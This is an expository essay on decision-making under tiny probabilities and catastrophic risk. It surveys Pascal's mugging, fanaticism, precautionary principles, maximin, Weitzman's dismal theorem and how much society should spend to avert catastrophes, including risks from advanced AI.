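*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) showed that even finite stakes can cause problems for expected value reasoning. The short dialogue is named after a problem that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had posed two years earlier. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise at one in ten quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return.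 Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and he gives up only one.

Pascal could have replied that larger promises are less believable. He reasons this way earlier in the dialogue, when he puts the chance that the mugger would repay him 100 livres at one in 1,000 and the chance of 20,000 much lower. This reply protects him only if the probability he assigns always falls at least as fast as the promise grows. He could also have said that keeping the wallet might, for all he knows, bring an equally vast reward, so the two possibilities cancel out.

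These replies work less well when there is evidence about what an action does. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks for a pint by appealing to the tiny but realistic chance that everyday actions affect humanity's future. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, an action with a one in 10¹⁵ chance of saving them has an expected value of ten lives, more than most people ever save.

### A paradox in 1,375 steps

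Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reached a similar problem without multiplying probability by value. In their story, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each later trade offers ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous probability. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

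The same paradox arises for losses. In this version, each step multiplies the number of deaths by ten and cuts the probability by 1%:

| Step | Deaths | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 98% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 459 | 10⁴⁵⁹ | 1 in 100 |
| 1,375 | 10¹³⁷⁵ | 1 in a million |

Each step seems worse than the one before, because ten times as many people would die and the chance hardly changes. If every step is worse, the last must be worse than the first. The same reasoning applies if the series starts with a billion certain deaths, so a government following this reasoning would have to let a billion people die rather than accept a one in a million chance of a sufficiently larger loss.

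Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must accept the whole series, reject a step somewhere, or give up transitivity. They call the first option recklessness, though others call it fanaticism, and they call the second timidity. Under the third, each step is worse than the one before, but the final step is not worse than the first.

Giving up transitivity could lead someone to lose money. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C might start with A, pay €1 for each exchange, and end up with A again and €3 less. Some philosophers accept intransitive preferences anyway, but Beckstead and Thomas do not pursue that view.

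The paradox works only if the stakes can keep growing. The series passes the world's population of about eight billion at the tenth step, when the probability is still 90%. If all 1,375 steps had to fit within eight billion deaths, each could increase the number of deaths by only about 1.7%. It is far from obvious that 1.7% more deaths with a 1% lower probability is a worse prospect. The paradox therefore loses much of its force when only people alive today are counted, though someone who goes by expected loss would still accept every step.

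### Accepting the result

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts that a tiny chance of enough value can be better than a modest amount for certain, because the alternatives seem worse. People who reject this view must, for example, turn down trades that look plainly good.

Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show how good those trades can look. A ticket has a one in ten chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 people. A second machine saves 10,000, but one time in 100 it fails and saves only 999. A third saves 100,000, or 998 when it fails, and so on. Each machine seems better than the one before. After 1,000 replacements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it fails, so the chance of saving anyone has dropped from 10% to 9.9%. Someone who agreed to every replacement has accepted that slightly lower chance in return for a vast increase in lives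 saved, a kind of trade that a timid theory sometimes refuses.

Accepting the result also leads to problems. Beckstead and Thomas prove that, under some very weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite gain, however small, to any finite gain, unless the infinite gain is proved impossible. A reckless person can also value a gamble like the St Petersburg game above every prize it could pay, and so would give up whatever prize they won for a new ticket.

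Defenders of fanaticism answer that people have poor intuitions about very small probabilities and very large numbers. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, accepts that first reactions may mislead but finds his objection grows stronger on reflection. He argues for a moderate theory that rejects fanaticism.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest way to avoid weighing a tiny chance of an enormous loss by its expected value is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, by Bradley Monton, defends doing this whatever the stakes, and Nicholas Smith had taken a similar position. On this view, Pascal would not hand his wallet to a mugger who promised him a vast but very improbable reward, and nobody would pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game.

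However, the cut-off has to be set somewhere. If it is one in 100,000, a hazard with a 0.0011% chance of killing everyone would count in full, while one with a 0.0009% chance would count for nothing. A tiny change in an estimate could therefore decide whether a government spends billions or nothing. People who use expected value above the cut-off would also still give up any certain benefit for a 0.0011% chance of a large enough gain.

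The answer also depends on how an analyst divides the risk. Suppose an accident could destroy humanity in ten separate ways, each with a chance of one in 200,000. If the analyst assesses each way separately, all ten fall below the cut-off and are ignored, even though their combined chance of one in 20,000 is high enough to count. The choice of time period matters in the same way, because a chance of one in a million a year becomes almost one in 10,000 over a century.

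*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number. If the top prize is $1 million, each outcome has a chance of less than one in a million. A player who ignored all outcomes that unlikely would have nothing left to evaluate, even though the average prize is about half a million dollars.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ignores the best and worst outcomes up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. Splitting an accident into ten no longer matters, because all ten results belong to the same worst tail. But this method ignores the cases that conditional value at risk averages, so a safety regulator who adopted it would disregard the disasters that a limit on large accidents is meant to prevent.

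Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a more modest defence. It argues that the evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, which can justify treating them as zero. This is a reasonable answer to a mugger who claims magical powers, but a poor reason to dismiss a technical safety estimate of one in a billion, because if such an estimate is wrong, the true risk is probably higher.

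### Putting a limit on how bad things can be

Timidity can also come from a limit on utility. Suppose an official measures the severity of N deaths by this formula:

severity = N ÷ (N + 1,000,000,000)

One billion deaths have a severity of 0.5, and no number of deaths reaches 1. A one-in-a-million chance of any loss, however large, is therefore never worse than about 1,000 certain deaths. The official obeys all four axioms and cannot be exploited by the mugger.

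But the same official would prefer a 50% chance of human extinction to the certain deaths of one billion people, even though the first option has four times the expected deaths. Counting only people alive today, extinction has a severity of 0.89, so a 50% chance of it scores 0.44, while the certain loss scores 0.5. A different formula would only change where the problem arises, since any limit on severity makes additional deaths count for less and less as a disaster grows. Beckstead and Thomas consider a limit less plausible for bad outcomes than for good ones, because additional years of misery do not seem to become less bad.

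A limit on total value also makes today's decisions depend on distant events. If the official's formula covered all deaths in history and a billion people had already died in disasters, one more death would count a quarter as much as the first. Wilkinson objects that, under views that reject fanaticism, a choice made now can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

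Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which she set out in a 2013 book, gives up the independence axiom instead. She holds that people can reasonably care about how an option's possible results are spread out, as well as about their average. For an option with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the formula is:

risk-weighted utility = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

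The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. It rises from 0 to 1 as p does, and r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

Take a plant with a one in 100 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and count each death as −1. The expected utility is −10. The cautious person gets:

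−1,000 + 0.99² × 1,000 = −19.9

The accident counts almost twice as much. The same function breaks the tie between hazards A and B, even if only people alive today are considered. It still counts hazard A as one death a year, because hazard A is certain, but counts hazard B as almost exactly two.

A factor of two is small compared with the differences between experts' estimates. Using p¹⁰⁰ instead of p² would make a very rare catastrophe count about 100 times as much, but a person with that function would value a 99% chance of a gain at only 37% of the gain. At its extreme, the method becomes maximin, the rule of looking only at the worst case. It also doesn't resolve the paradox. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a large enough payoff can make up for any positive weight, however small, unless utility has a limit, and for losses the extra weight makes small probabilities matter more.

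Each answer therefore conflicts with something most people believe. Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. On that view, two governments could weigh the same small chance of catastrophe differently without either being irrational.

### How small is too small?

The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below one in 10,000, roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day. Safety regulators take much smaller chances into account, down to one in a billion per flight-hour. This is weaker evidence against a cut-off like Buffon's than it seems, because an airline fleet flies so many hours that some accidents become likely. No similar repetition turns a small chance of extinction into a regular event.

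The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that people who wear seat belts and helmets guard against very small risks, and nobody calls them fanatical. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees about seat belts but replies that people wear them habitually to reduce a larger overall risk. It does not follow that they should make any sacrifice, however great, for a one in a million chance of a huge benefit.

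Most of the estimates for AI are well above these levels, so anyone who trusts them cannot dismiss the risk as too small to count. Even the median expert's lowest figure for a catastrophe by 2030 was eight times Buffon's cut-off, and a chance of one in 100 would be 100 times it.

A single safeguard may still change the risk only slightly, for example from 5% to 4.9999%. A cut-off for unlikely outcomes does not remove this case, because extinction remains a likely enough outcome with or without the safeguard. What is small is the difference that the safeguard makes, and its expected value depends heavily on who counts:

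| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Lives saved on average, present people only | Lives saved on average, with 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 10,000 |

At €2 million per life, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth €16 billion even if future generations count for nothing. A government can therefore justify large spending without deciding whether to count them. A reduction of one in a trillion is worth only €16,000 if only people alive today count, but €20 billion if future lives count too. Nobody has evidence precise enough to show whether a particular safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion or raises it by the same amount. If both are equally likely, the safeguard's expected benefit is zero, however many future lives are at stake.

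## When should the worst case decide?

Calculating an expected value requires probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on a model for estimating them. American regulators have relied on cost-benefit analysis since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes deep uncertainty as a major blind spot of the method, for which decision science has no agreed solution. One response is to let the worst possible outcome guide the decision, either loosely, as precautionary principles do, or strictly, under a rule called maximin.

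### Weak and strong precaution

Governments often ignored early signs of danger because nobody had yet proved the cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos and lung disease, where proof often came too late to prevent severe harm. Under weak precautionary principles, lack of proof does not excuse inaction. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify delaying cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

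Under strong versions of the precautionary principle, people should not act until someone has shown that the action is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) quotes the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982: if "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

Some versions fall between these two. Suppose early studies suggest that a new solvent may damage the liver. Under a weak principle, the regulator may restrict it before the evidence is conclusive. Under a stricter one, the regulator might keep exposure below the lowest level at which anyone has found harm, or make factories install the best available filters. Under the strictest, the regulator would ban the solvent unless its maker showed that it posed no appreciable risk.

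Hardly anyone objects to the weak version of the precautionary principle, but it gives officials little guidance. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Orri Stefánsson (2018) calls the Rio Declaration's wording a truism, because no reasonable rule would require full certainty before recommending cost-effective measures against serious damage. Officials still have to work out which measures are cost-effective, which requires the probabilities they lack.

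### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a farmer has to choose between two kinds of wheat without knowing how likely a drought is. The numbers come from an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, here read as tonnes of grain:

| | Normal year | Drought | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy wheat | 7 | 6 | 6 |
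| High-yield wheat | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Under maximin, the farmer plants the hardy wheat. The farmer only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst, without knowing their probabilities. But the farmer gives up eight tonnes in a normal year to gain one tonne in a drought. If droughts came once in 100 years, the high-yield wheat would produce 14.9 tonnes a year on average and the hardy wheat 6.99. The hardy wheat is easier to defend if the farmer's family would starve on less than six tonnes.

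The philosopher John Rawls used the maximin rule to derive principles of justice. The economist John Harsanyi (1975) attacked the rule in a review of Rawls's work, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers. One is dull and badly paid but in New York, and the other is excellent but requires a flight to Chicago the next day. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the New Yorker to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Someone who lived by the rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes selects a reasonable option, but only when that option has the highest expected utility or comes close to it.

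Harsanyi's examples are strongest against using maximin when people know the odds fairly well, as they do for flights. He thought that people should also assign probabilities when the evidence is poor, but defenders of maximin doubt that such probabilities are meaningful enough to act on. Even so, his objection applies to any disaster that someone can imagine. A government that followed maximin would have to reject a new vaccine if it could conceivably leave everyone infertile, unless refusing it could end just as badly.

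Maximin also gives no reason to pay for a safeguard that makes the worst outcome less likely but still possible. If a safeguard lowers the chance of extinction from 5% to 1%, the worst possible outcome is extinction with or without it.

### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue maximin by restricting it. He took his conditions largely from Rawls, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them as follows:

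- Decision makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

An imaginary case meets all four conditions. The 2,000 inhabitants of an island depend on a single source of fresh water, and a company offers each household €50 a year for permission to test a new drilling fluid in the rock below. Geologists cannot say how likely the fluid is to reach the water, but a similar fluid has ruined wells elsewhere. The islanders live comfortably and would barely notice the money, while losing their water would force them to leave. They can reasonably refuse without first estimating the probability of contamination.

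Doctors may be just as unsure about the long-term effects of a new drug against an epidemic that kills a fifth of its victims, and some of those effects may be terrible. But without the drug many patients will certainly die, so the doctors care a great deal about doing better than the minimum. The second condition therefore fails, and Gardiner's principle does not require them to refuse the drug.

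Gardiner's example of ordinary precaution is buying insurance. He thought the argument over climate policy was really about whether the conditions for deciding by the worst case held, for instance which outcomes are unacceptable. People could have a similar argument about advanced AI. Someone content with present technology may agree that there is little to gain above the minimum that precaution secures, but someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will not.

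The conditions make maximin more plausible but also require some of the judgements it was supposed to avoid. To decide whether a threat is realistic, people need at least a rough idea of its likelihood, and they can disagree about where to draw the line. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about central cases, and proposes a variety of precautionary practices from navigation as a better match.

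*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that a wish to avoid risk justifies precaution better than a dislike of unknown odds does. If so, the islanders could have a good reason to refuse even after the geologists had worked out the odds. That reason could lead them to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring all the others.

### When every option could do harm

Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who demands years of testing before approving a medicine protects patients from harmful drugs, but lets people die whom the medicine would have saved. If the principle prohibits anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the medicine and withholding it. Similarly, a country that gives up nuclear power because a reactor might melt down will probably burn more coal,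 which pollutes the air and warms the climate.

Sunstein argues that people overlook the harm precautions can cause because they consider only part of the problem. They feel losses more keenly than missed benefits, believe that nature is harmless, and notice dangers that come easily to mind. When a new drug kills a patient, the victim is known and the family can sue, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if the drug had arrived a year earlier.

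This criticism is strong when both options threaten similar harm. It is weaker when one option could kill a few thousand people and the other could kill everyone, because a regulator can then take precautions against the larger danger and accept the smaller one.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposed a principle of this narrower kind, that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst cases when catastrophic outcomes are possible. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason because the costs of precautions come at once and the benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes the probabilities are unknown. Someone who always goes by expected value could accept the first two reasons, since they concern mistakes in applying that rule, but the third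 may require a different rule.

Sunstein's *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) argues that maximin itself may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* suggests that people may be unable to assign probabilities to the outcomes of AI. The narrower principle still gives no clear answer when either choice could lead to catastrophe. For example, developing AI could cause a catastrophe, but delaying it could leave humanity without a defence against an engineered pandemic.

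### Precaution only against ruin

The former options trader Nassim Taleb and his co-authors reserve precaution for systemic ruin in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). By systemic ruin they mean harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, such as the extinction of humanity. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. Where ruin is possible, they want nobody to proceed without near-certainty that the action is safe, whatever its benefits.

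They argue that small risks of ruin accumulate, so someone who takes a one in 10,000 risk 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin. They also argue that the harm of ruin is infinite because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it.

Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about scientific models should make people more cautious. If a climate model may be wrong, warming could be milder than predicted or much worse, and the chance of a milder outcome does not make up for the risk of ruin. This matters most where the distribution of harm has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme harm falls only slowly as the harm gets worse. Taleb and colleagues expect fat tails in closely connected systems, where a single failure can spread, as in the 2008 financial crisis.

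Taleb and colleagues apply their test to two technologies. A nuclear accident can do great damage, but they regard the damage as local and well studied, so they accept cost-benefit analysis for nuclear power on a limited scale. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed with wild plants. They argue that traditional breeding changes plants gradually, and that harmful varieties die out locally before they can spread everywhere.

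Each step can be challenged. Ruin becomes certain only if people keep taking risks that do not shrink fast enough. If the first risk were one in 10,000 and each later risk were half the one before, the total chance of ruin would always stay below one in 5,000. Treating any real chance of ruin as infinitely bad creates the same problem for expected value as infinite gains do. If building a technology and not building it both carry such a chance, the two options come out equally bad, even if ruin is much more likely under one of them. Humanity's future may also be enormously but not infinitely valuable, and then the size of the probability matters.

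The decision also depends heavily on the factual judgement that a technology could cause ruin. A committee of the US National Academies reported in 2016 that it had found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones. This would not satisfy Taleb and colleagues, who rightly argue that evidence of ruin always comes too late. But if no amount of evidence can show that a technology is safe, the decision depends entirely on who classifies it as a possible cause of ruin.

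### Stefánsson's impossibility results

Most defenders of precaution accept small increases in the risk of catastrophe in exchange for large enough benefits. Stefánsson points out that most people welcome AI research despite warnings of catastrophe, because it promises fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses. He proved that two natural ways of allowing such exchanges lead to problems, even if people can only rank outcomes by likelihood, without giving probabilities. The figures below are invented to make the proofs easier to follow.

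A principle for avoiding catastrophe could ignore small differences in risk. Suppose it favours the safer of two policies only when their chances of causing a catastrophe differ by at least five percentage points. A government starts with a policy that carries a 1% chance. It then makes ten changes, each adding half a point to the chance but bringing enough benefit to make up for it. Every new policy is at least as good as the one before, so the last should be at least as good as the first. But the last carries a 6% chance of catastrophe, five points more than the first, so the principle requires the government to prefer the first. These preferences violate transitivity, a basic requirement of expected utility theory.

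The other way is to set a threshold and tolerate any risk below it. Suppose the threshold is one in 1,000 and a regulator is asked to approve 20 farm chemicals. Each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing an environmental catastrophe, and each brings enough benefit to deserve approval. Together they carry a risk of about one in 500, so under this rule the regulator should approve each chemical individually but reject the set. Stefánsson argues that to avoid this conflict, the regulator would have to consider together all the chemicals for which anyone might ever seek approval, which is not feasible.

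Aviation regulators have partly solved the second problem by choosing a tolerable total risk and dividing it among an assumed 100 possible system failures. A chemicals regulator could do the same, but would have to guess how many applications will arrive.

Stefánsson's results do not refute every precautionary principle. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) criticised an earlier proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson, partly because it assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson's results also do not apply to someone who thinks they never can, but that person must refuse any benefit, however great, that comes with a non-negligible increase in the chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson finds this position too implausible to discuss. His results also do not cover cases of complete ignorance, in which nobody can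 even say which outcome is more likely, or principles that guide what to believe rather than what to do.

### Acting without probabilities

Someone who can neither calculate an expected value nor accept maximin still has other methods. Suppose a coastal city does not know how far the sea will rise. It can build a low wall, a high wall, or a low wall on foundations broad enough to carry a higher one later. If the sea rises a lot, the city has to replace an ordinary low wall or raise the extendable one. The total costs, in millions of euros, are invented:

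| | Sea rises little | Sea rises a lot | Highest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| High wall | 300 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Extendable wall | 140 | 320 | 320 | 40 |

Maximin selects the high wall, because its highest cost is the lowest of the three. Another rule, minimax regret, compares the choices by how much more each could cost than the one that turns out cheapest. It selects the extendable wall, which is never the cheapest but costs at most €40 million extra. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over which rule better expresses precaution. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it takes account of forgone benefits, while Hansson prefers maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst cases.

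Robust decision-making extends this kind of comparison to thousands of possible futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out the method in a 2003 book. The city's planners would simulate each wall under many combinations of sea level, storms and building costs. They would look for conditions in which a plan fails, such as the sea rising faster than builders can raise the wall, then improve the plan and test it again. They would aim for a plan that works acceptably in as many futures as possible.

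A plan chosen to work across many simulated futures usually costs more than the best plan for the future that arrives. The analysts also have to choose which futures to simulate and what counts as failure. If a plan succeeds in 9,999 simulated futures and everyone dies in one, the chance of extinction is not necessarily one in 10,000, because nobody has shown that the futures are equally likely. The planners must still decide whether that one failure rules out the plan.

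A safety margin keeps an activity well below the level at which people expect harm. Toxicologists often set a limit at a hundredth of the dose that caused no harm in animals, and the EU's code of practice for AI also uses safety margins. A margin protects people from moderate errors, but it can be expensive. Around 2001 the American government considered lowering the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. Sunstein puts the cost at over $200 million a year and the lives saved at six to more than 100 a year, which works out at about $2 million to $33 million per life. A margin also helps little if nobody knows which quantity to limit.

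The extendable wall lets the city decide later whether to build higher. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) recommends that when regulators face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood, they buy an "option" to prevent it later. Here the option costs €40 million, which the city loses if the sea hardly rises. A related method is to start with steps that can be reversed. For example, a seed company can grow a new crop in a sealed greenhouse before planting it outdoors, and destroy it if something goes wrong. This slows the company down, and a small trial may miss harms that appear only when millions of people eat the crop.

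Sometimes it is best to wait for more information. Suppose a new drug would save 5,000 lives a year, but might have a hidden defect that would eventually kill 200,000 people. If a one-year trial would certainly reveal the defect, waiting saves lives on average when the chance of a defect is above one in 40. As with the €10 billion safeguard, the regulator only has to judge whether the chance is above or below the break-even point. If the trial would find the defect only half the time, the break-even chance rises to one in 20. If the trial could not find the defect at all, the delay would lose 5,000 lives without reducing the danger.

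## How much should society pay to avoid a catastrophe?

A regulator who delays a drug to test it can compare the deaths the delay may cause with the deaths testing may prevent. Most precautions cost money, though, so a government has to decide how much to pay to make deaths less likely. Economists have a standard method for ordinary hazards, but it is less reliable when one event could kill everyone.

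### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people each have a one in 100,000 chance of dying from a faulty heater, and each would pay $100 for a repair that removes the danger. Together they would pay $10 million, and the repairs would prevent one death on average. Economists would say the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This figure describes how much people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. Economists usually estimate it from surveys or from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

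Agencies multiply this value by the number of deaths a rule would prevent and compare the result with the cost, as HSE did for chemical sites. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies routinely use values of about $10 million or more. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth:

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

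This is more than the average American produces in a year (about $85,000), but the money protects all of a person's remaining life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger will come once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income each year could be appropriate, before allowing for how well the spending works.

The method works best for small risks. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of death would have to pay $5 million at the same rate to avoid a one in two chance, and probably does not have that much, so the rate cannot hold for large risks. Even avoiding a 1% chance of death would require $100,000 from each person at this rate. For the 340 million people in the United States, that comes to $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

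Adding up individual values also treats the deaths as separate, so it leaves out what is lost when nobody survives, including future generations. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) counts the certain death of 10% of the population the same as a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's risk is 10% in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people would not. The economist Judith Chevalier warns in *Existential AI risk* (2025) that societies may instead be willing to pay less to prevent extinction than the sum of individual values implies.

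### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In the heater example, the probability and the loss are both known. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked what happens when nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He called his answer the dismal theorem.

Weitzman begins with people's consumption in the distant future. If economists knew the spread of possible growth rates, they could use a normal distribution, in which extreme outcomes quickly become very unlikely. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, and the true spread may be larger than the data suggest. Averaging over all possible spreads produces a distribution that looks almost the same in the middle but has a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the normal distribution's.

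Marginal utility is the benefit of one more unit of consumption. An extra loaf of bread matters more to a starving person than to a rich one. Economists most often write marginal utility as 1/c^γ, where c is consumption and γ measures aversion to risk. If γ is 2, people with a tenth of today's consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do now.

The theorem multiplies this value by the probability of each outcome. The probabilities below are invented, but they fall at the kind of rate that Weitzman's argument produces:

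| Consumption left, as a share of today's | Value of an extra unit | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 102,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 5.9 million | 0.17 |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 105 million | 0.95 |
| 1/100,000 | 10 billion | 1 in 977 million | 10 |
| 1/10,000,000,000 | 10²⁰ | 1 in a trillion | 100 million |

As outcomes get worse, their probability multiplied by the value of an extra unit of consumption falls at first, so an analyst might ignore the rest of the tail. The product then grows without limit, because the value of an extra unit eventually rises faster than the probability falls. The total over all outcomes is infinite, so people today should be willing to give up any amount of consumption to guarantee one more unit in the future.

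Weitzman averaged 22 climate studies and put the chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by more than 7°C at about 5%. After allowing for feedbacks such as gases released by thawing soils, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". In 2021 the UN's climate panel judged it very likely that a doubling would cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming, though its range leaves out some of the slow feedbacks that Weitzman added. The panel's range makes his figures look too high, but his theorem does not depend on them.

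### Nordhaus, Millner and the limit on losses

The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The value of an extra unit of consumption must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of such low consumption must fall too slowly to offset that growth. If each tenfold drop in consumption were 1,000 times less likely than the one before, the products in the table would shrink tenfold at each step and the total would be finite. Nordhaus also found it implausible that a society would pay any price to avoid even the smallest chance of zero consumption.

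In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) divided criticisms of the theorem into three groups, which concern its relevance to policy, its fat tails and its measure of utility.

Critics who dispute the theorem's relevance point out that it is about the first unit people save, not the total they should save. Suppose future consumption will equal today's, except for a one in 1,000 chance that it will be zero. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and no discounting, the first euro saved for the future has unlimited value, but people should save only about 2.2% of their consumption, because each euro saved makes the next one less valuable.

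Millner answers that this assumes the savings are certain to reach the future, whereas cutting emissions only makes extreme warming less likely. He extended the theorem to this case, using the rate at which damage grows with temperature in Nordhaus's own climate model and a published estimate of how slowly probability falls as warming gets more extreme. If cutting emissions does not make the tail of that distribution any thinner, expected welfare has no finite value when γ is above 1.5. Millner thinks extensions of the theorem can also answer the objections to fat tails.

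He accepts the criticism of the utility measure. A slightly different formula gives finite answers even with fat tails, but someone has to choose it, and the choice determines how bad society considers a catastrophe to be. Asking citizens may not settle which formula to use. Millner shows that even if every person puts a limit on how bad an outcome can be, the total for a varied population may have no limit, because a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate it.

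Weitzman had already avoided an infinite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption below which people die. If γ is 2, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption when a life is worth 100 times a year's consumption, and about 0.1% when it is worth 1,000 times. The answer still depends heavily on the minimum. In the table, the total is about 1 if the minimum is 1% of today's consumption, and more than 10 if it is 0.001%.

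For human extinction, the world's population limits the number of deaths, but the value to put on the loss is unclear. Weitzman thought the right figure was presumably much higher than the value of a single life, and might be closer to that of a whole civilisation. Weitzman's theorem therefore does not justify unlimited spending, but it shows that an analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes because they are speculative may be leaving out most of what matters.

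### Several catastrophes at once

A government also has to choose which catastrophes to prevent. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that it should not necessarily prevent them all, even if preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own.

Suppose that people would permanently give up 50% of their consumption to rule out a devastating pandemic, and 20% to rule out a solar storm that destroys power grids. Preventing the pandemic costs 20% of consumption and preventing the storm costs 15%, so each passes its own cost-benefit test. If γ is 2, Martin and Pindyck's rule amounts to choosing the highest score here:

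| Policy | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.00 |
| Prevent the storm only | 1.25 ÷ 1.176 | 1.06 |
| Prevent the pandemic only | 2 ÷ 1.25 | 1.60 |
| Prevent both | 2.25 ÷ (1.25 × 1.176) | 1.53 |

Each cost enters as 1 ÷ (1 − cost), and these terms are multiplied together. Each benefit enters as 1 ÷ (1 − willingness to pay) − 1, and these terms are added to 1. The best policy is to prevent only the pandemic. With the pandemic prevented, people expect to be richer, so losing the same share of their consumption to a storm would hurt less. They would then give up only 11% of what they have left to prevent the storm, less than the 15% that prevention costs.

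The example covers catastrophes that destroy wealth. If catastrophes kill, there is also an opposite effect, in which preventing one makes preventing another more valuable, because someone who is safe from a pandemic has more years to lose in a war. In both cases, a government that studies each threat separately can choose the wrong set of policies.

### The case without future generations

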